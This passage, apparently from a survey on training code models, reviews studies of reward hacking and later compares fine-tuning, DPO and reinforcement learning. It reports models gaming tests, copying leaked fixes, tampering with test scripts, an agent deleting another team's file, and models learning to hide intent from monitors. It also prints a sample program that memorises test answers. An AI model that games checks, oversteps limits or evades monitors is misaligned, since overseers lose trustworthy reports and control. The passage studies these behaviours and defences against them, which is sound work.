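
In another version, any answer containing a certain word passed. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound solutions, and accuracy levelled off. When it was "python", they began to write Python-like code followed by invented output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The outcome depended mainly on how common the rewarded habit was at the start of training and whether it tended to go with correct answers.

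Using reliable verdicts in some updates can limit the damage. Using the true answers in one of every ten updates mostly restored learning where it had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required them in one of every two. Nobody has shown that the same proportions apply to code, but a developer could run a slow, thorough set of tests on some updates and a faster one on the rest.

Another option is to remove tasks whose tests are wrong. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used a language model to inspect software repair tasks, including the project's files and tests, and judge whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Reinforcement learning on the tasks that passed gave better results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. Bad tasks were especially common among tasks the model never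 solved. A task-writer rewarded for difficulty could therefore be producing faulty tests rather than hard problems.

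## When models pass the tests without doing the task

A gap in the tests that lets a wrong program through by accident also rewards a model for using the gap again. In the running example, the extra test `[3, 3, 1]` caught the program that forgot duplicates, but adding tests doesn't stop this one:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    answers = {(1, 2, 3): 2, (3, 3, 1): 1}
    return answers[tuple(xs)]
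```

It looks up the tested inputs in a table of expected outputs and crashes on everything else. A model that can see the tests can write a program like this for almost any task, and each new visible test only means one more entry. (If the model also writes the tests, it can weaken them instead, which is the collusion that Code-A1 was designed to prevent.)

Reinforcement learning reinforces programs that pass the tests without doing the task, just as it reinforces correct ones. The model may at first write a program that memorises the tests only by chance, but on a hard task this may be the only program in its group that passes, and GRPO then strongly reinforces it. A correct algorithm usually helps only with similar tasks, but memorising works wherever the tests are visible, so updates from very different tasks push the model towards memorising.

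### Exposure under three kinds of training

A filter keeps the memorising program because it passes the tests. On tasks the model can't solve, programs like it may be the only ones that pass. Preference learning may pair the memorising program with a genuine attempt that failed, and train the model to favour the memorising one. Filtering and preference learning can only reinforce hacks already in the data, unless they collect new programs during training. Reinforcement learning can make a rare hack common and produce new ones.

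*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this problem with an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine some numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the file that checks its answer. The training reward depends on that check, but the researchers also compared each answer with the original puzzle, so they could count exactly how often the model passed the check without solving the puzzle.

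Of eight models trained with GRPO alone, only two learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning on the 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the check. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate to over 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. In another experiment, with three small models and 2,000 examples each, hacking began later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were.

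So keeping only programs that pass the tests can still leave a model with a habit that only shows up in later training. The hacks in this experiment came from another model, but a model's own filtered programs could contain them too. The experiment compares fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't include preference pairs, so we can only reason about how exposed preference learning is.

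### Leaked fixes in coding-agent training

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team describes training an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on software repair tasks built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project on GitHub. Each task's tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

The paper separates unfaithful tests from reward hacking. A test is faithful if passing it means the task was done, and unclear instructions or badly matched tests make it less faithful. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a weakness, which it can do even when the test is faithful. The clearest example is an agent that finds the real fix and copies it. The resulting code is correct, so the pass isn't a false positive in the usual sense, and better tests wouldn't change the result. But rewarding the copied fix trains the model to look for the answer instead of finding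 the bug.

Such leaks happen easily because the tasks come from public projects whose bugs people have already fixed. A project's version history may contain the later fix, and an agent with internet access can look up the original pull request. The team had already deleted the later history and cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated reviewer to examine the agent's attempts on the training tasks.

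| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of these attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All attempts | 100 | 60.0 |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3 | 72.3 |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Searching the version history | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Tampering with the testing scripts | 8.3 | 41.5 |

Retrieving the solution was the only method associated with a clearly higher pass rate. The team takes the lower rates in the last three rows as a sign that closing the known leaks had worked. That may be right, but an agent could also use these methods mainly on hard tasks, in which case a low pass rate doesn't show that they were useless.

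The team then added a monitor that checks the commands, network accesses, opened files and edits in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns. When the monitor finds a match, training penalises the tokens involved. After each stretch of training, an agent reviews recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and recurring new tricks are added to the list.

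The next table compares training with and without the monitor. Passes that set off the monitor are "flagged" and the rest are "clean". The last column is the total, which is what an ordinary benchmark would report.

| SWE-bench version | Clean passes | Flagged passes | All passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | 36.5 → 65.0 | 41.4 → 0.7 | 77.8 → 65.7 |
| Multilingual | 50.7 → 66.3 | 23.8 → 0.8 | 74.5 → 67.2 |
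| Pro | 33.4 → 50.3 | 20.6 → 0.1 | 54.0 → 50.4 |
| Average | 40.2 → 60.5 | 28.6 → 0.6 | 68.8 → 61.1 |

The monitored model has a lower pass rate than the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at pass rates would have chosen the unmonitored model, which cheated on more than a third of its attempts. Late in training, the unmonitored model's pass rate could stay high while its rate of passing without cheating fell sharply.

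The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates how much the model's programming improved. For the agent trained without the monitor, a flagged pass counts as a failure even if the agent could have fixed the bug without the leak. Training and scoring also used the same monitor, so a pass that used a trick the monitor missed counts as clean.

Models can also exploit checks other than tests. For web pages, the team used language models to judge the code and screenshots, and the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with a judge that clicked through the finished page.

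### ImpossibleBench: tasks with no honest way to pass

Hacks are usually hard to distinguish from solutions automatically. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. The "one-off" version changes one expected output. In the running example, `[3, 3, 1]` might have to give 2. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that expects a different output for the same input. No program that follows the task description can pass, so every pass is a hack.

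Claude Sonnet 4 made the changes to the tests for 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench, the researchers removed any altered tests that still passed with the original fix or with no change to the code. The models could read and edit the tests and usually had several tries, but the researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

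GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. More capable models generally hacked more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 hacked less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

These rates are for finished models in an artificial situation, so they don't show how often a model hacks when the tests are sound, or which part of its training is responsible. Some passes may also result from misunderstandings. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop a program from using outdated settings, but an altered test required those settings to take priority. The model followed the test and gave backward compatibility as its reason.

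### Newer models and other measures

In August 2026, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*) ran ImpossibleBench on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All four hacked between 78% and 100% of the tasks. The apparent sharp rise since GPT-5 may not be real, because the instructions strongly affect results on this benchmark. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1% by changing only the prompt. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the four newer models hacked at most 2% of the time.

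The broadest recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating here includes both tampering with a scorer and overstepping other limits. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using.

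| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Small differences in this table mean little, since each scenario ran only five times and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 goes from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

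Claude Opus 5's hacking rate was 14% in Gray Swan's runs, at least 78% on the impossible tasks and at most 2% on EvilGenie. *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, an earlier benchmark built on text games, also found that a model's hacking rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another. A low score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do with a training reward it could exploit.

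### Does the habit spread beyond the tests?

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning can lead to it. According to Faisal, Anthropic published a similar finding in August 2026.

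*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested one possible remedy. The researchers first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping the model would not treat its own hacks as a sign of bad character. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 LiveCodeBench problems with wrong tests and known loopholes. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

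Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found much less spread. They trained some copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution of five rules, including being honest and never gaming an evaluation. This character training combined documents about the rules, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge. They then trained the original model and these copies on coding tasks that rewarded hacks.

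Training on a reward it could exploit raised the original model's hacking rate on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench from 3% to 38%. This is more direct evidence than the rates for finished models, because it compares the same model before and after that training. The character-trained models learned to hack there too. Using questions about the constitution for about a quarter of the training material, with a reward for following it, didn't reduce the hacking.

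Outside coding, the effects of this training were small. All the models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated office situations. One character-trained version lied more, but ordinary training on bug fixes also increased lying, so the hacks may not be the cause. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero. The character training also still had some effect, as the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule.

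In a separate experiment, the researchers directly rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%, while the character-trained models did so for 60%. By step 120, the rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models first reasoned that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. This shows that a reward can override a trained rule, but it isn't evidence that gaming tests leads to harm, because the training rewarded harm directly.

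It is unclear why some studies find emergent misalignment and others don't. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model, trained only a small set of added parameters, and ran the character training once per constitution. All their coding environments could be hacked, whereas a developer's real environments would include some that could be hacked and some that couldn't.

Hacks can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents based on six leading models could see each other's submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. The share was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

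This could matter for training systems that put earlier attempts or tasks back into the prompt, as RLEF and Absolute Zero do. A rejected hack gets no reward, but it may still serve as an example in a later prompt. Nobody seems to have measured this during training.

### Restoring and hiding the tests

The simplest defence is to restore the original test files before scoring, as Self-play SWE-RL does. Zhong and colleagues tried this by making the tests read-only and undoing any changes. It helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, because over 79% of the hacks by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks were edits to the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code that recognises the test, so restoring files stops fewer of their hacks.

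Hiding the tests works better against these methods. A model can't write the memorising program at the start of this section without knowing the inputs. On ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful hacks to almost zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. As a compromise, RLEF shows some tests and keeps others private. But hidden tests don't help against a copied fix, which passes them all. Preventing copying requires closing the leaks, and the Qwen Team's results suggest that closing the known ones isn't enough.

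### Telling the model to stop

A model given a faulty test needs an option besides passing or failing it. Zhong and colleagues let models report a problem and end the task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's hacking rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on the original benchmark. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

The wording of the task also matters, but the size of its effect varies. The strictest prompt, which told models to stop when tests were wrong, cut o3's rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, switching from a looser prompt to a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

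Roth and colleagues tested warnings by leaving a folder with the solution and tests where the agent could find it. They counted any access to these files as a hack.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.5 | 47.7 |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9 | 59.8 |
| Don't read this folder | 0.0 | 16.3 |

The middle row is the most realistic, since a developer who knew about a leak would close it. In that row, the warning halved one model's rate but did not lower the other's. The figures without a warning may exaggerate the problem, because the note in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, told the user so and offered to start again without it.

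All these results concern models that had already been trained. During reinforcement learning, an instruction competes with a reward for ignoring it, and in experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, the reward outweighed the rule against gaming evaluations. A fairer experiment would also reward the model for reporting faulty tests, but that requires knowing which tests are faulty.

### Detecting hacks

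If hacks can't be prevented, a second model might recognise them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark for testing this. It has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, of which 268 contain hacks, covering 54 types. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them.

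The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given several to compare. The second figure is an average of F1 scores, which also take false alarms into account, although the paper describes it as the share of hacks detected. Random guessing would score about 50% on this mixture, so the result is poor even with comparison. Models had particular trouble with hacks that they could recognise only by understanding the purpose of the code. Comparing transcripts is useful for GRPO, which already produces a group of attempts at each task.

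Hacks were easier to detect in simple programs. On ImpossibleBench, Claude models caught 86–89% of the hacks in LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% in SWE-bench tasks. Khursheed and colleagues found that on SWE-bench tasks, monitors caught fewer hacks by the character-trained models than by the original model, apparently because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where hacks were harder to spot.

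Detection was easier for the Qwen Team's monitor in one respect, because its input included network accesses and opened files, not just the finished code. But making a monitor part of the reward can also teach the model to evade it. Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen Baker and others, in which penalising a model for what a monitor found in its reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions. If the monitor used in training finds a hack rate close to zero, that could therefore mean that the model stopped hacking or that it learned to avoid the monitor. Telling these apart requires a check that wasn't used in training.

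## Supervised, preference and reinforcement learning compared

The systems described so far differ in their models, tasks and tests, so one can't rank the training methods by comparing their scores. Some researchers have applied two or more methods to the same starting model, but few have covered all three kinds of training. Several of their results seem to conflict, mostly because the researchers held different variables constant.

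### Preference learning on SelfCodeAlign's answers

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, asked whether preference learning works better on a base model or on its instruction-tuned version. They used both versions of five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they ran the SelfCodeAlign pipeline but kept the failing answers it normally discards, then paired one random passing answer with one random failing answer to the same task. This gave 33,000 to 70,000 pairs per model.

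The model was first fine-tuned on the passing answers, then trained on the pairs with DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN is meant to teach the model to imitate best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a scorer picks the best one. Best-of-n sampling works well but multiplies the computation needed for every request. BoNBoN fine-tunes the model on the best answers and adds a preference loss that contrasts them with the worst. If a model passes with probability $p$ on one try, the best of $n$ answers passes with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.3$ and $n = 8$, a model that imitated best-of-n sampling perfectly would therefore pass 94% of the time on its first try. The real gains were much smaller. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval+.

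| Model | Before | Fine-tuned on passing answers | Then DPO | Then BoNBoN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 32.3 | 42.1 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 54.9 | 52.4 | 50.6 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, base | 67.1 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, instruct | 81.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, base | 39.6 | 36.6 | 37.8 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, instruct | 64.0 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 64.0 |
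| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 28.0 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruct | 62.8 | 58.5 | 62.8 | 59.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B, base | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B, instruct | 31.7 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 29.9 |

The paper's best headline result is a 42% relative improvement for the Llama-3 base model, from 37.2% to 53.0% on the original HumanEval. On HumanEval+, the fine-tuning stage produced almost two thirds of that model's gain and brought its score to 42.1%, close to the 42.7% that Wei and colleagues reached by training the same base model with SelfCodeAlign.

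The worst of the main results, a 40% decline for the CodeLlama base model, means little because the model's HumanEval score only fell from 3.0% to 1.8%, or from about five problems to three. The same model solved 55.6% of MBPP before training and 60.8% after DPO, so its low HumanEval scores probably have more to do with the prompt format than with programming ability.

Sivapiran and Uddin report that preference learning improved the instruction-tuned models in 51% of cases on functional benchmarks, by 4.9% on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they count improvements in only 15.8% of cases, no change in 36.8% and declines in 47.4%. Their scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ fit the second count better. Of 20 results for instruction-tuned models, four went up, six stayed the same and ten went down, with an average loss of about one point. Eight of the ten results on EvalPerf, a benchmark of program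 efficiency, went up, which may explain part of the higher count.

Starting from a base model gave larger gains but usually a worse final model. No trained base model matched the original instruction-tuned version on HumanEval+, though the Llama-3 and CodeLlama base models beat theirs by two or three points on MBPP+.

### Readability, style and signs of failure

The researchers also made preference pairs for instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation. GPT-3.5 rated the results from 0 to 10. BoNBoN raised the scores of four of the five base models, a steadier improvement than on correctness. But some large percentage gains again started from tiny scores. The base CodeLlama's 75% gain, the largest in the average ratings, took it from 0.48 to 0.84. Among the instruction-tuned models, only Llama-3 improved clearly, from 5.42 to 6.53 with DPO. CodeLlama got worse, and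 the other three hardly changed.

GPT-3.5's ratings were within three points of a human rater's 85% of the time, but three points is a generous margin on this scale. With a margin of one point, chance-corrected agreement was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect. Small changes in these ratings are therefore not very meaningful.

Three signs went along with failure:

- **A very low starting score.** Models that solved fewer than about 10% of problems rarely benefited. With only five models, this threshold rests mostly on CodeLlama.
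- **A decline during fine-tuning.** Only a quarter of the models that got worse in the first stage fully recovered in the second. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 kept falling, for example, while DPO brought the smaller DeepSeek model back to its original score.
- **Uneven results.** Models whose scores moved in different directions on different tasks were less reliable than models with steady scores.

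The decline during fine-tuning is the most useful sign in practice, because a developer can check for it before paying for the preference stage.

Sivapiran and Uddin warn that their results may not hold for models above 70 billion parameters. They did not test bug fixing or whole classes. They note that pairs written by one model may teach that model's stylistic habits instead of general quality. The pairs probably also contain false negatives, since SelfCodeAlign's tests sometimes reject correct answers.

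### Rejection sampling against DPO

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, tested more directly what training on the failing programs adds. Three instruction-tuned models each wrote eight programs for problems from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and the researchers used existing tests to check which ones passed. Using about 3,000 pairs of a passing and a failing program, they trained one copy of each model on only the passing programs and another on both, with DPO. Each cell in the table gives the HumanEval+ score, then the MBPP+ score.

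| Model | Before | Rejection sampling | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 77.4 / 66.7 | 73.8 / 66.7 | 82.9 / 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 70.7 / 65.1 | 70.1 / 63.5 | 73.2 / 67.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 32.3 / 45.8 | 30.5 / 45.5 | 34.8 / 46.6 |

Counting the original HumanEval and MBPP as well, rejection sampling lowered nine of 12 scores in the paper and raised one, while DPO raised all 12. These results contradict the paper's description of rejection sampling as helpful but less so than DPO. PLUM's rejection-sampling baseline did similarly badly on instruction-tuned models.

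The researchers also trained CodeQwen and DeepSeek-Coder on each other's pairs. DeepSeek-Coder originally scored 70.7% on HumanEval+, which rose to 73.2% with its own pairs but fell to 69.5% with CodeQwen's. CodeQwen still improved with DeepSeek-Coder's pairs, but only to 79.9%.

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 3,868 pairs of programs for problems from APPS. The table shows the share of 500 other APPS problems that each model solved at least once in five tries.

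| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

The results most likely conflict because the programs came from different sources. Miao and colleagues trained each model on programs it had written itself. An instruction-tuned model already gives its own correct programs a fairly high probability, so imitating them teaches it little, while its mistakes provide new information. Yin and colleagues took their programs from people and from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on these is mostly distillation, and a small model can learn a lot from better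 programmers. But their DPO pairs, like the ones that hurt DeepSeek-Coder in the swap, were not written by the model being trained.

### Where DPO moves the probability

Yin and colleagues explain their result differently. They tracked the probabilities of 500 training examples and found that DPO made both the preferred and the rejected programs less likely. The lost probability went to whatever output was already most likely under the model.

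Suppose a model gives three programs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only training pair prefers the first to the second. DPO can reach its lowest loss with probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8, because the loss is lowest whenever the second program's probability is zero and the first's is not. If the third program is wrong, this change makes the model worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the first program reaches its lowest loss only when that program has a probability of 1.

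But if the goal is fast code, the third program might be faster than the one the researchers preferred. Yin and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning to be enough when one can verify the best answer, as with correctness. They expected DPO after fine-tuning to help when a better answer may exist, as with speed, simplicity or brevity.

The evidence for this is mixed. Adding DPO raised the number of problems with a correct and efficient solution for four of the six models, but only by one or two out of 500, and it lowered the number for Magicoder by 13. Fine-tuning alone did better on simplicity for five of the six models. The clearest support is that, for every model, adding DPO increased the share of passing programs that were concise.

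The same study also tested a combined loss, APO, which starts close to ordinary fine-tuning and gives DPO more weight as the model becomes more confident. It never beat fine-tuning on correctness. Training on the correctness data took 122 minutes with fine-tuning, 219 with DPO and 344 with both in sequence.

### Reinforcement learning against the others

Miao and colleagues also argue that DPO suits code better than PPO. They point out that test-based rewards are coarse, since a program with one mistake can get the same score as a program with ten. DPO can give two failing programs different implied rewards even though it learned only from passes and failures. One of their example tasks is to return 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. One wrong program computes the sum but swaps the two answers, and another never adds up the digits. A rule-based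 reward gives both programs the same score, while the trained DPO model gives the first a higher implied reward.

They did not train a model with PPO, however. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) did, and found that PPO outperformed DPO in experiments that included programming contests. That result is now mainly of historical interest, as researchers have largely moved to GRPO and its relatives. A finer reward also isn't always better. Li and colleagues gained nothing from rewarding the share of tests passed.

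Reinforcement learning with RLEF also outperformed fine-tuning on successful conversations, by about 13 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports a similar result for software repair. On 270 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, the base model solved 31.9% and a fine-tuned version solved 35.2%. Of the versions trained further from the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, one using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone solved 39.6%, and one whose reward also covered the agent's own checks solved 43.0%.

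These versions all start from the same fine-tuned model, so the effect of the reward is fairly clear. But they all had extra training that the fine-tuned model did not, so the comparison doesn't show what more fine-tuning with the same compute would have achieved. Neither this comparison nor the one in RLEF includes DPO.

### New kinds of task

Saying that training "generalises" can mean that the model gets better at new kinds of task, keeps its old abilities, or solves problems it could not solve before. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

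The broadest evidence on new tasks comes from reinforcement learning. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks that experts had written. The reward was the share of hidden target checks that passed, or zero if the model's change broke something that had worked. One pass through the tasks improved the model's results on all six outside benchmarks.

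| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0 | 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The improvement was also statistically significant on the three task sets released after the researchers collected their training data, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. The model also improved under two agent programs that it had not used in training.

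This transfer is wider than SelfCodeAlign or simple self-distillation achieved, but reinforcement learning may not be the reason. Experts wrote the 1,700 training tasks, which covered two kinds of work, both close to what the benchmarks measure. The experiment did not compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning the same model on good solutions to the same tasks.

Where researchers measured both stages, fine-tuning transferred too. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, the score on SWE-Bench Pro, which was not in the training data, rose from 2.3% to 15.7% with fine-tuning and then to 20.2% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning contributed more on SWE-Bench Verified issues from projects absent from training, where the score rose from 28.9% to 32.2% with fine-tuning and then to 40.0%. Self-play SWE-RL also transferred to bug reports in ordinary language through reinforcement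 learning, but on tasks the model had made itself.

### Keeping old abilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared how much models forget under fine-tuning and GRPO. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on safety. The next table shows results for the two larger models, with fine-tuning data from Llama-3.3-70B. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

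| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
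| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from fine-tuning, but the model then learned less of the new task.

The researchers explain the difference with two versions of the KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for the new task, fine-tuning minimises the first of these sums, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the second:

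$$\sum_o \pi^*(o)\log\frac{\pi^*(o)}{\pi_\theta(o)} \qquad\qquad \sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o)}{\pi^*(o)}$$

The first sum is large when the ideal model often gives answers that are unlikely under the current model. Training then has to move a lot of probability to those answers and may take it from any other text. The second sum weights each answer by how often the current model gives it, so training mostly shifts probability among answers the model already produces.

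In a simulation where the model had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact, while fine-tuning damaged the old one. When the model was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot more than fine-tuning, as one might expect from an objective that can settle on one good kind of answer and abandon the rest. Real language models presumably resemble the two-peak case more.

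Three further experiments point to fresh samples as the main cause of the reduced forgetting. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without the KL penalty as with it in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's comparison within groups, learned less but also forgot little. The third experiment fine-tuned models on their own correct answers. They still forgot a lot when they generated all the answers before training, but little or nothing when they generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

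In *Retaining by Doing*, training a model on its own output was not enough to prevent forgetting if that output came from an older version of the model. This matters for SelfCodeAlign and the basic version of PLUM, which collect all their programs once, but none of the tasks in *Retaining by Doing* involved code. The closest coding evidence comes from simple self-distillation, which also samples only once and made some of the smaller models worse at other tasks.

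### Problems the starting model couldn't solve

A language model gives some probability to every possible program, unless the sampling settings exclude some. With unlimited tries, a base model could therefore solve anything, so an ability is only "new" for a given number of tries. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 tries. If training raises the rate to once in 100, the chance is 92%. A user would reasonably call that a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

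In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning doesn't create new reasoning abilities and can remove some. They found that the trained models did better than their base models when given one try but worse when given many, on coding as well as mathematics and visual reasoning. As training continued, pass@1 rose but pass@256 fell.

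Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply that reinforcement learning encourages correct reasoning and reduces lucky guesses. Given hundreds of tries, a base model may reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates its pass@k. This objection is weaker for code, because a program with faulty logic seldom passes a thorough set of tests by luck.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned the measurements instead. Estimates of pass@k for neighbouring values of $k$ use the same samples, so two curves can cross by chance and then stay crossed. Yang tested nine public models trained by reinforcement learning, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual length limits, only one model's crossing was statistically supported, and only narrowly. It was no longer supported after correcting for the number of tests.

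Length limits also distort the comparison. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, and its trained version in 12.2%. On short Python functions with the same limit, two models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base model on a single try and showed no clear loss with more tries. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse than their base model at every number of tries up to 64.

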